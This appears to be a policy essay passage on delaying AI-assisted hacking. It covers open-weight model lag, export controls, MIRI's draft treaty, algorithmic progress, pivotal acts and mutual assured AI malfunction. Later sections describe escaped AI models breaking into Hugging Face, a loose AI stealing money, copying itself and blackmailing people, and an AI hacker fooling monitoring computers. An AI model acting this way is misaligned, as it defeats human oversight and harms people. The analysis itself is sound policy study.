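For the timing rule, L is fixed at 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro's level of general ability. The 93-day figure measures how dated the best open-weight model had become by December. L is still unknown for anything that requires a stronger model, because no open-weight model has reached that level.

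The 64-day lag is also counted to the release of the weights in November. Moonshot had already launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), so counting to the launch gives a lag of at most 60 days after Fable 5.1. Until it released the weights, though, Moonshot could still monitor customers' use of the model and cut them off. It had also reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before release, so the model's lag in hacking was probably longer than 64 days.

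### Running a model after downloading it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026) describes it as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need roughly the following hardware.

| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | H100s | Eight-chip servers |
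|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes (uncompressed) | 6 terabytes | 75 | 10 |
| 1 byte | 3 terabytes | 38 | 5 |
| Half a byte | 1.5 terabytes | 19 | 3 |

The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Many large Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each task. This reduces computation, but the whole model usually has to stay in memory because any part might be needed. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, three eight-GPU servers cost $72 an hour. A criminal gang could afford that, though it would also need someone able to make the servers work together.

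Most users can pay a hosting company to run the model instead of finding the hardware themselves. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) counted seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them for $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A host can keep records and close accounts, as the developer of a closed model can, but a customer who loses one account can try another host. An attacker who wants to avoid all monitoring has to find the hardware and run the model without a host.

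Serving many customers takes far more hardware. Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

People with only a gaming computer have to wait longer for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year. If that still holds, a new ability reaches people who can rent servers after several months, and almost anyone with a good home computer some months later.

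### What the lag gives defenders

Defenders who can use the best closed models have about four to seven months before attackers can download a model with similar hacking skill. By the timing rule, a defence that takes 24 months would still leave people exposed for 17 to 20 months.

Closed models' lead may be longer after a big jump in capability. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch AI's hacking index in April 2026, and in mid-October the best open-weight model scored 160. If the index is accurate, L for that level of skill was at least six months. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so everyone else had to rely on them to find and repair flaws, or start later with a weaker model.

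Developers can lengthen the lag by delaying a model's release, without keeping it closed for good. Before publishing GLM-5.3, for instance, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. Closed developers can also make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a trick that can help them extract the model's reasoning. The American rule on rented chips may also slow Chinese developers, though the falling cost of training helps them.

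### Decisions to stop open releases

Ending open releases would lengthen the lag more than anything else. China matters more than any other country because its companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in that speech, and argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness.

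On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage.

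No Chinese model was thought to have passed the first limit, and only four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third limit is vague enough to cover many more models. A separate entry would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

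The draft would let Beijing refuse or delay open releases without ending them altogether. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures such as automatic licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, which could temporarily shorten the lag. Exporters already have to register, although it is unclear which activities count. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December.

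Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen flagship, and that Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced its model's offensive abilities before release. One way to reduce those abilities is to leave hacking material out of the training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that this makes misuse harder but is "not perfect". It could make open-weight models trail further behind closed ones in hacking without changing how far they trail overall, provided that attackers can't cheaply train the missing skill back in.

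The United States has mostly not restricted open-weight releases. In August the White House set up a voluntary pre-release review that covers closed American models with leading hacking ability but exempts American open-weight ones, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Officials may still ask to review open-weight models if their abilities jump. In July, Nvidia, Meta and other companies had urged policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early, arguing that this would drive users to Chinese models, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026). According to Zhou, by mid-October Washington had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist either, and was turning to bans on government purchases of their models.

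Raschka's figures give a rough idea of what a halt in China alone would achieve. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, published two days earlier, which was 177 days behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Without Kimi and its Chinese rivals, the lag in general ability would therefore have been about six months instead of three. Because people had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, a halt announced that day would have brought this benefit only with later models, and only while American developers remained behind.

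## Treaties strict enough to make denial reliable

Ending open releases in China alone would lengthen the lag by only about three months. Denying attackers these models for decades would require an agreement that binds almost every country and covers chips, training and research. The most detailed draft of such an agreement could probably hold back models stronger than today's for some years. But its limits would soon have to cover ordinary computers unless governments also stopped most research into more efficient training, and it would barely affect attackers who use models that are already public.

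### The draft of November 2025

The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues mainly want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but they expect a halt to reduce misuse as well. They call many of their numbers best guesses and concede that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the plan.

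The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers and organise inspections.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Holding up to 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of chips in 2025) | No registration |
| Holding more than 16 | Only in a declared, monitored facility |
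| Training a model with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors must approve the run and its methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |

The draft treaty sets its limit on training below the amount of computation developers had already used. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and the limit in China's proposed export rule is a hundred times higher than the treaty's. Scher and colleagues set the treaty's limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will make small training runs more powerful.

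Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. They would update a register of the chips at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the facility. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. Police would have to find the smaller clusters through sales records and informants.

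The draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work governments must monitor and which they must ban, and the ban would extend to publishing and teaching. Work on AI for a single use, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, inspectors would interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to follow, but that millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI.

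American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at a training site and approve each mid-sized run in writing. If someone suspected a secret site, the host country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. However, the Council must approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own soil. The other country would then have to rely on satellites, on spies and on informants, to whom the draft offers asylum.

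Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, although those countries could still rent monitored chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb any country's AI hardware if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. But those strikes led to inspectors losing their access, and a similar threat may make governments hide their chips instead of declaring them.

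The draft's largest gap in protection against criminals is the models that already exist. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those with published weights. They hope to prevent large modifications, but by their assumptions 16 unregistered H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks, and removing a model's safeguards takes far fewer operations. The limit on cluster size would hinder users of the very largest models, because it also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes and Kimi K3 needs about 1,500 even when heavily compressed, but smaller models would fit easily.

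Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that controls on training could suffice if governments acted before anyone had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm. Once such a model exists, they say, inspectors would also have to control how people run models, which is more invasive. By October 2026 the best open-weight model had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking score. An agreement meant to stop AI-assisted hacking would therefore probably need the more invasive controls from the start.

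### Why the limits would have to tighten

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed it performs about 1.25 × 10^22 in a year, and 16 of them perform 2 × 10^23. A training run of 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit, would take those 16 chips about 50 years, so today an unregistered cluster poses little danger of this kind. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the same chips need

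time = 50 years ÷ g^t

Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, it would improve 243-fold in five years, cutting the 50 years to about 11 weeks. A gang could then do the work in a garage without registering anything.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | over 6 years |
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10^23 | 19 months |
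| 3 times | 4.1 × 10^22 | 11 weeks |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | 2.3 days |
| 9 times | 1.7 × 10^20 | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent of full speed, which would divide every time in the table by two and a half. The 11 weeks for a threefold yearly gain would become about a month.

A 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the threefold rate from language models published between 2012 and 2023. Several other estimates are similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates of about three to four times a year.

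Newer work tends to give higher figures. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability based on their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra computation raises ability, and attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. Their central estimate for this remainder is a sixfold gain per year, but results from the three families ranged from 1 to 50 times. When they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a ninefold gain, with a range from 3 to 40.

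The highest figure, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), is 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It includes gains from the training that developers do after a model's first, largest run, and it measures how much less compute later developers need to match an ability that others reached first. This is close to what matters for denial, because an attacker would also be matching what others had already done. But sixteenfold gains every year for five years would cut the garage project to 25 minutes, and such an implausible result is a good reason not to project so short a trend that far.

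There is also evidence that small projects benefit much less from better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Together with others from earlier research, these improvements explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5 times a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the size of the training run.

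If this holds, a group with 16 chips would need years rather than weeks. But the test models had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a useful hacking model has, so a serious criminal project might benefit more than the test models did. The threefold rate remains a reasonable basis for planning, but it isn't reliable enough for a treaty meant to last decades.

Regulators can use the same arithmetic to work out how fast to lower the limit on unregistered chips. To keep the same protection, they would have to divide it by g each year. At a threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and below one after about two and a half years. At a sixfold rate, it would fall below one in about 18 months. Soon afterwards the rules would cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and call doing so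 "certainly not morally desirable".

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on research to slow the efficiency gains that would otherwise lower the safe limit on chips. If the ban slowed the yearly gain to 20 per cent, the limit would stay above one H100 for about 15 years. But a single secret discovery could undo much of that. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A new idea that good would immediately reduce the safe limit from 16 chips to two, and a handful of people might find it with ordinary hardware.

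Policing ideas about algorithms would not be enough, either. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests better training data may account for most of the gains. If so, inspectors would also have to watch people who collect and clean text, many of whom would not think of themselves as AI researchers. Kembery adds that the most capable AI systems may speed up the search for more efficient methods, which would be another reason to restrict how people use existing models.

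### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers how much surveillance a society might need if dangerous technology became cheap. He suggests that at some level of technology, civilisation would almost certainly suffer devastation unless it left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have a very wide range of motives.

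He illustrates the danger by supposing that scientists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have relied on controlling uranium, and the threat of punishment would not have deterred everyone. Even if only one adult in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 600 such people in the world today.

Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. His most extreme illustration is a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear. It would send encrypted sound and video for software to scan, and officials would examine anything suspicious. According to an article posted to a mailing list as *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, he estimated that fitting everyone with a $140 tag would cost less than 1 per cent of the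 world's yearly output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, or slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates, so money would not be the main obstacle.

Bostrom offers the tag as a thought experiment and does not recommend it. He claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason for surveillance and global government, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also discusses how a despot could use both. The critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* at first treated his ideas as a complete plan, but its author accepted in the comments that this was too strong.

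*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, but a few hundred would be enough if the means were cheap enough. The essay makes a better objection when it questions whether dangerous technology must keep advancing, because governments that can slow research may never need the tags. MIRI's draft proposes slowing AI research.

The hypothesis also concerns only civilisation-scale devastation. It might justify intrusive measures against AI that helped people make pandemic pathogens, but it gives much less support to similar measures against fraud or ordinary hacking.

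### What inspectors would need to see

Strict limits require inspectors to look inside other people's computers. Under MIRI's draft treaty, anyone planning a mid-sized training run would have to submit the training code and give inspectors supervised access to the data, which might include medical records or trade secrets. Researchers are working on checks that reveal less.

The simplest check uses the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so a facility with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model. This check reveals almost nothing about the facility's work. However, someone could defeat it by learning to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research.

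The operator could also log everything its chips did, and inspectors would rerun random samples from the log on trusted machines to see whether the results matched. If 1 per cent of the entries were false, 300 samples would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Inspectors would see only the samples. They would still have to count the chips and measure the power supply, because an operator could leave a secret run out of the log.

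Two further methods would hide even the samples. In confidential computing, a chip runs a program in a sealed part of its hardware and signs a statement of which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation followed a rule without revealing the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes confidential computing as potentially very useful for treaties. It reports that the leading kind of zero-knowledge proof still added an enormous amount of computation in early 2025 and did not conceal a model's design.

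None of this can yet replace inspectors against a government that wants to cheat. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 estimate, expect secure monitoring built into chips to need another two to five years of development. Retrofitting existing chips might then take one or two years, and replacing them about four. Until then, the draft would require inspectors on site and require operators to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

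Most of these methods also check only for training. An inspector who knows that a data centre is only running a finished model still does not know whether a customer is using it to attack a hospital. Scher and colleagues say that checking for dangerous uses is much harder than checking for new training, and they do not know how hard it would be. To catch criminals, somebody would have to examine customers' requests, as developers of closed models already do, so methods that hide the requests from everyone cannot catch them.

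### Who would hold the power

A government that can see what every large computer is doing could use the same access against journalists or opponents. The draft also gives a few people considerable authority. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits on training, chips and research for up to 30 days. The Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, could amend the agreement for all members without their consent. Each country could veto the other's proposals, but neither veto would protect a Brazilian company, or a Chinese dissident whose own government ran the local monitoring. Having AI systems do the inspections might reduce what officials see, but somebody would still control those systems.

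Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They propose to limit the monitors' authority to narrow purposes and make the monitoring more transparent, and they point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. Their comparison with the present course is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It gives little reason to accept the same powers to stop hackers, who would not gain that kind of control.

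Lasting denial would probably also leave a few permitted developers or government laboratories in charge of the strongest models. Hospitals, banks and power companies would then depend on the same few systems, and a single flaw or bad decision could affect them all. Having fewer holders does make theft less likely. If each holder has a 1 per cent risk of a leak each year, the chance of ten years without one is 90 per cent with a single holder and 61 per cent with five. But if the single holder's model leaked, defenders might have done little to prepare for an attacker who had it.

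Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, base much of their case against nonproliferation on this kind of fragility. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, that enforcement would have to become ever harsher as costs fall, as Toner also argues, and that concentrating AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences where attacks do their damage. For example, an AI model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a thief, but an email provider can check where the message came from and where its links lead, whichever model wrote it.

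Scher and colleagues answer, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may favour the attacker too strongly to defend against. They also argue that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have capable AI before all critical infrastructure is secure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would give defenders far more time. The dispute is therefore partly about pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker where an attacker can use a new model the day it appears while a hospital needs months to install a fix.

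The argument for resilience against hacking holds whoever is right about the long run. Even if every government signed MIRI's draft treaty now, anyone with a legal, unregistered cluster could keep using the open-weight models they have already downloaded, and software owners would still have to fix the flaws those models can find. The case for a treaty is stronger for abilities that no public model yet has, especially in biology, where a few more years of denial might be very valuable. Governments would have to agree before a model with those abilities was published, and enforce the limits on research as seriously as the limits on chips.

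## Aligned AI as the enforcer against unaligned AI

A treaty on AI needs somebody to enforce it, and governments may never sign one. Some researchers have therefore argued that whoever first builds a very capable aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend, should use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. An unrestricted AI may obey its user perfectly, even if the user is a criminal, but the fear is that nobody can control an unaligned AI. Forceful versions of the proposal need an AI about as dangerous as the ones it would stop. Modest versions are safer, but they work only if governments are willing to act on what the AI finds.

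### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, is the best-known advocate of this argument. He assumes that an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, would kill everyone once it became powerful enough. He also thinks that alignment is so difficult that most developers would fail at it, and that others would build AGI soon after the first developer succeeded. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building a fatal AGI three months or two years later. He thinks a few major governments could not stop it either if they were unwilling to start a nuclear war over it.

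If he is right, one company's safe AI does little to protect anyone else. Suppose that 20 developers eventually build AGI and each has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal mistake. The chance that all 20 avoid one is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. If the first developer's AI is certain to be safe, the chance rises only to about 14 per cent, because the other 19 developers each face the same risk as before.

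Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which superintelligences are aces. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and every other card is some lesser AI. The dealer keeps going until an ace appears, however many lesser cards come first. An act is pivotal if it stops the deal or greatly changes the odds, for example by raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent. Slowing the deal by 1 per cent does not count, nor does building a perfectly safe "AI", for which Arbital's examples include Google Maps and a rock with a sum painted on it.

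Yudkowsky thinks the first aligned AGI could be a limited system that only carries out one large task for its operators, which might be much easier to make safe than one that shares all human values. Arbital's list of possible tasks includes preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with little collateral damage. Another is to scan the brains of perhaps 50 researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each could do about 27 years of alignment work in a day.

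These tasks are narrow in purpose but require very broad abilities. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it to show roughly how much power the task demands. The AI would have to find chips worldwide and overcome owners who wanted to keep them, using methods that people had not been able to devise. A system that could do this could also do many other things. He therefore concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", since people could already do anything a weak, safe AI could do.

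That last step is open to doubt, because a fairly weak AI might do something that people can do but only far too slowly, such as reading every line of code in a large data centre. But this would help only if somebody acted on the findings, and Yudkowsky has little hope that governments would.

The definition also excludes much that would be useful against misuse. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, people stretch the term when they apply it to things that delay AGI by a few years or decades. But if a defence takes 24 months to build, a two-year delay could prevent any exposure at all. A commenter on the piece would drop the term altogether, arguing that it draws an artificial line between kinds of action and encourages people to look for heroic ones, which rarely makes a complex system safer.

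### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. But in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) he argues that the first developer should not therefore destroy its rivals' hardware. A company will probably develop other startling abilities on the way to AGI, which it can show to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can help bring in regulation, so the company does not have to do everything itself at the last minute.

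Critch also thinks the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. The company would need staff who were comfortable with hostility toward the rest of the world, and other organisations would stop cooperating with it. As the team grew, members would suspect one another of disloyalty. Departing employees would spread word of the plan, and rivals who feared for their property, or even their physical safety, would race harder and take more risks. If the company got powerful AI first, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could interfere.

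He also worries about theft of the weights, because the head of such a company would be employing people willing to break the law for the greater good, and one of them might walk out with the AGI on a thumb drive.

Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI companies to build that ability. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposes that many states and companies each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can disable computers with electromagnetic pulses. One country might design the devices while others decide whether to install them, and people could correct mistakes before the system covered the world.

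Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening than his only because it was vaguer. He reasonably asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Dividing the work among many institutions makes it harder for any one of them to seize power, but the system would need just as much surveillance.

Other commenters disagreed about which route was more practical. One pointed out that governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though its risks are easier to understand than AI's and far less money is at stake. He thought a single organisation was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a group of governments. Another answered that governments would treat anyone who destroyed the world's GPUs as an enemy and then rebuild the factories, so the AI would have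 to defeat every army or become a world government to make the destruction last. This commenter argued that building such an AI safely might be no easier than persuading the governments.

Events since 2022 give Critch some support. AI's growing ability to hack got governments' attention, and by late 2026 the White House had a voluntary review of leading closed models and China had drafted export controls. But neither measure would stop a determined developer, the kind Yudkowsky's argument is about.

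### What each step asks of the AI

Enforcement involves detecting a forbidden project, finding out who is responsible, deciding whether to act, and stopping the work. An AI could help with each step. The power it needs depends mostly on whether the people under investigation cooperate.

| Step | If the project's owners cooperate, the AI would | If they resist, the AI would |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | read code and logs at declared sites | break into private networks to find hidden sites |
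| Attributing | check records for human analysts | trace owners who disguise themselves |
| Deciding | report whether one rule was kept | judge the danger, perhaps within hours |
| Stopping | do nothing, since officials can cut the power | disable computers against active defences |

**Detection** at a declared site can be done by an AI with few powers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could examine a project's code and commands on site and give inspectors only a verdict on compliance. A human inspector might memorise or leak trade secrets, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A thousand inspections could reveal no more than 125 bytes, far too little to leak a model's weights. The AI inspector must understand complicated software and resist attempts to fool it, but it needs no internet connection or ability to act, so its developers can keep every other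 limit in place. However, both sides have to trust the verdict, and each may suspect that the other trained the inspector to lie.

Finding hidden sites is much more intrusive and produces more mistakes. Suppose an AI screens 100,000 computing sites, ten of which are running forbidden projects. If it caught 99 per cent of those and wrongly flagged one innocent site in a thousand, it would raise about 100 false alarms and ten correct ones. An enforcer that attacked on every alarm would therefore hit innocent sites about ten times out of eleven.

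Attributing an attack mainly takes patience with evidence. If a government had blamed a hostile state for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's escaped models carried out, it could have retaliated against the wrong country. An AI that investigates such cases has to be able to read malicious code, but it doesn't need permission to attack anyone.

People can decide how to respond to an unaligned AI as long as they have time, but they may have very little if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. They suppose that overall progress speeds up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of development into a year and six months of ordinary progress into about 18 days. Officials who need weeks to agree on a response might hand the decision to the enforcing AI, which would mean trusting its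 judgement as well as its obedience.

Stopping a project in a known building takes a court order and someone to switch off the power. A company's AI generally can't legally break into a stranger's computers, even to stop a dangerous project, while the people running that project may ignore the law. A government could give its own AI wider powers, but they would apply abroad only with the other country's consent.

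The enforcer therefore needs to be most capable and least restricted where cooperation has failed completely. An AI that could find and disable well-defended computers anywhere would also be a powerful weapon for anyone who stole it. Any strong defensive AI poses the same problem.

### If an AI is already loose

An AI might already be running outside anyone's control by the time enforcers learn of it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could behave like a rogue state. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. A capable AI could do the same to pay for computing power. It could also spread copies of itself across many data centres and blackmail people who got in its way. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people might never regain control.

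Speed would matter greatly because defenders would have to find and eliminate every copy of the unaligned AI. If they have an independent 99 per cent chance of eliminating each copy, their chance of eliminating all of them is about 90 per cent when there are ten copies and below 1 per cent when there are 500.

Critch's network of electromagnetic pulse devices is meant for this kind of emergency, but commenters on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* found several ways it could fail. There would be too much monitoring for people to do, so computers would have to do most of it. A superhuman hacker could alter those computers so that they raised no alarm, shield some of its own machines, or send false signals that the devices had fired. A false alarm could also set off a pulse against harmless computers. If the suspected AI was in China or Russia and the device was in the United States,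 firing it would look like an attack.

One commenter who knew hardware in detail thought people exaggerated the risk of hacking. Engineers can already make systems that are effectively impossible to hack. They store the program in memory that nobody can rewrite, allow very few inputs and have three separate computers vote on every action. This works for a switch that does one simple thing, but the detector is much harder to protect because it has to take in all kinds of data and receive updates as AI changes. A sensible design would therefore separate the two and let people operate the switch even when the detector has not raised an alarm.

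No design can make the pulse itself selective, so it would damage a hospital's computers along with any copy of the AI running nearby. Governments would therefore have good reason to try cutting off networks and power first, since those measures are reversible, but the disruption they cause would also grow as the AI spreads.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can restrain one another without waiting for an aligned AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. If one country seems close to a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it controls the system or loses control of it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

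The sabotage could escalate in stages:

1. spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
2. secretly stealing weights, spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often;
3. openly hacking data centres or their power stations, or deleting code;
4. physically attacking data centres or power stations;
5. attacking many data centres at once, or threatening things unrelated to AI.

Human spies and hackers could do much of this today. Hendrycks and colleagues say that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone. Protection is much harder. An underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and remains vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that MAIM is already the default relationship between the AI superpowers.

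This is also an argument against a national pivotal act. If the United States tried to build superintelligence first and impose terms on everyone else, satellites could easily detect the project, and China would probably attack it before it was finished. Critch's fear of a race between companies therefore also applies to states, which could respond to a rival's project with missile strikes.

Deterrence works best when everyone can recognise the act that will bring retaliation. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a training run can become dangerous without any outward change. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that thresholds need defining. They want states to explain in advance what they would do at each stage and to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. A state that grants those inspections has accepted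 something close to a treaty, although Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a way to gain stability without lengthy negotiations.

Another difficulty is that sabotage does not deter anyone if nobody notices it. Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But once a government believes its rivals are sabotaging its training runs, it may blame them for its own engineers' failures.

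Cyberattacks may also achieve too little. They might close a data centre for days or weeks, but a large country has dozens under different owners, and AI can help those owners improve their security. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. If cyberattacks delay a rival by only weeks, however, a state serious about stopping it will have to consider missiles, which could start a war between nuclear powers. To reduce the harm, Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing data centres far from cities and having states agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear attack. Physical attacks could also end inspections, as they did in Iran.

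MAIM does not apply to criminals and terrorists, who have no data centres to threaten. Even between states, Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. The standoff would be useful because it would give states time and a motive to agree on inspections, and it could plausibly do that between two governments that each feared the other's next model.

### Holding one's own without stopping anyone

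Aligned AI may not need to stop its rivals if it has far more resources. This view depends on a premise from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much influence.

The name comes from a game theory proof about symmetrical games in which having an extra move on the board never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore cannot have such a strategy.

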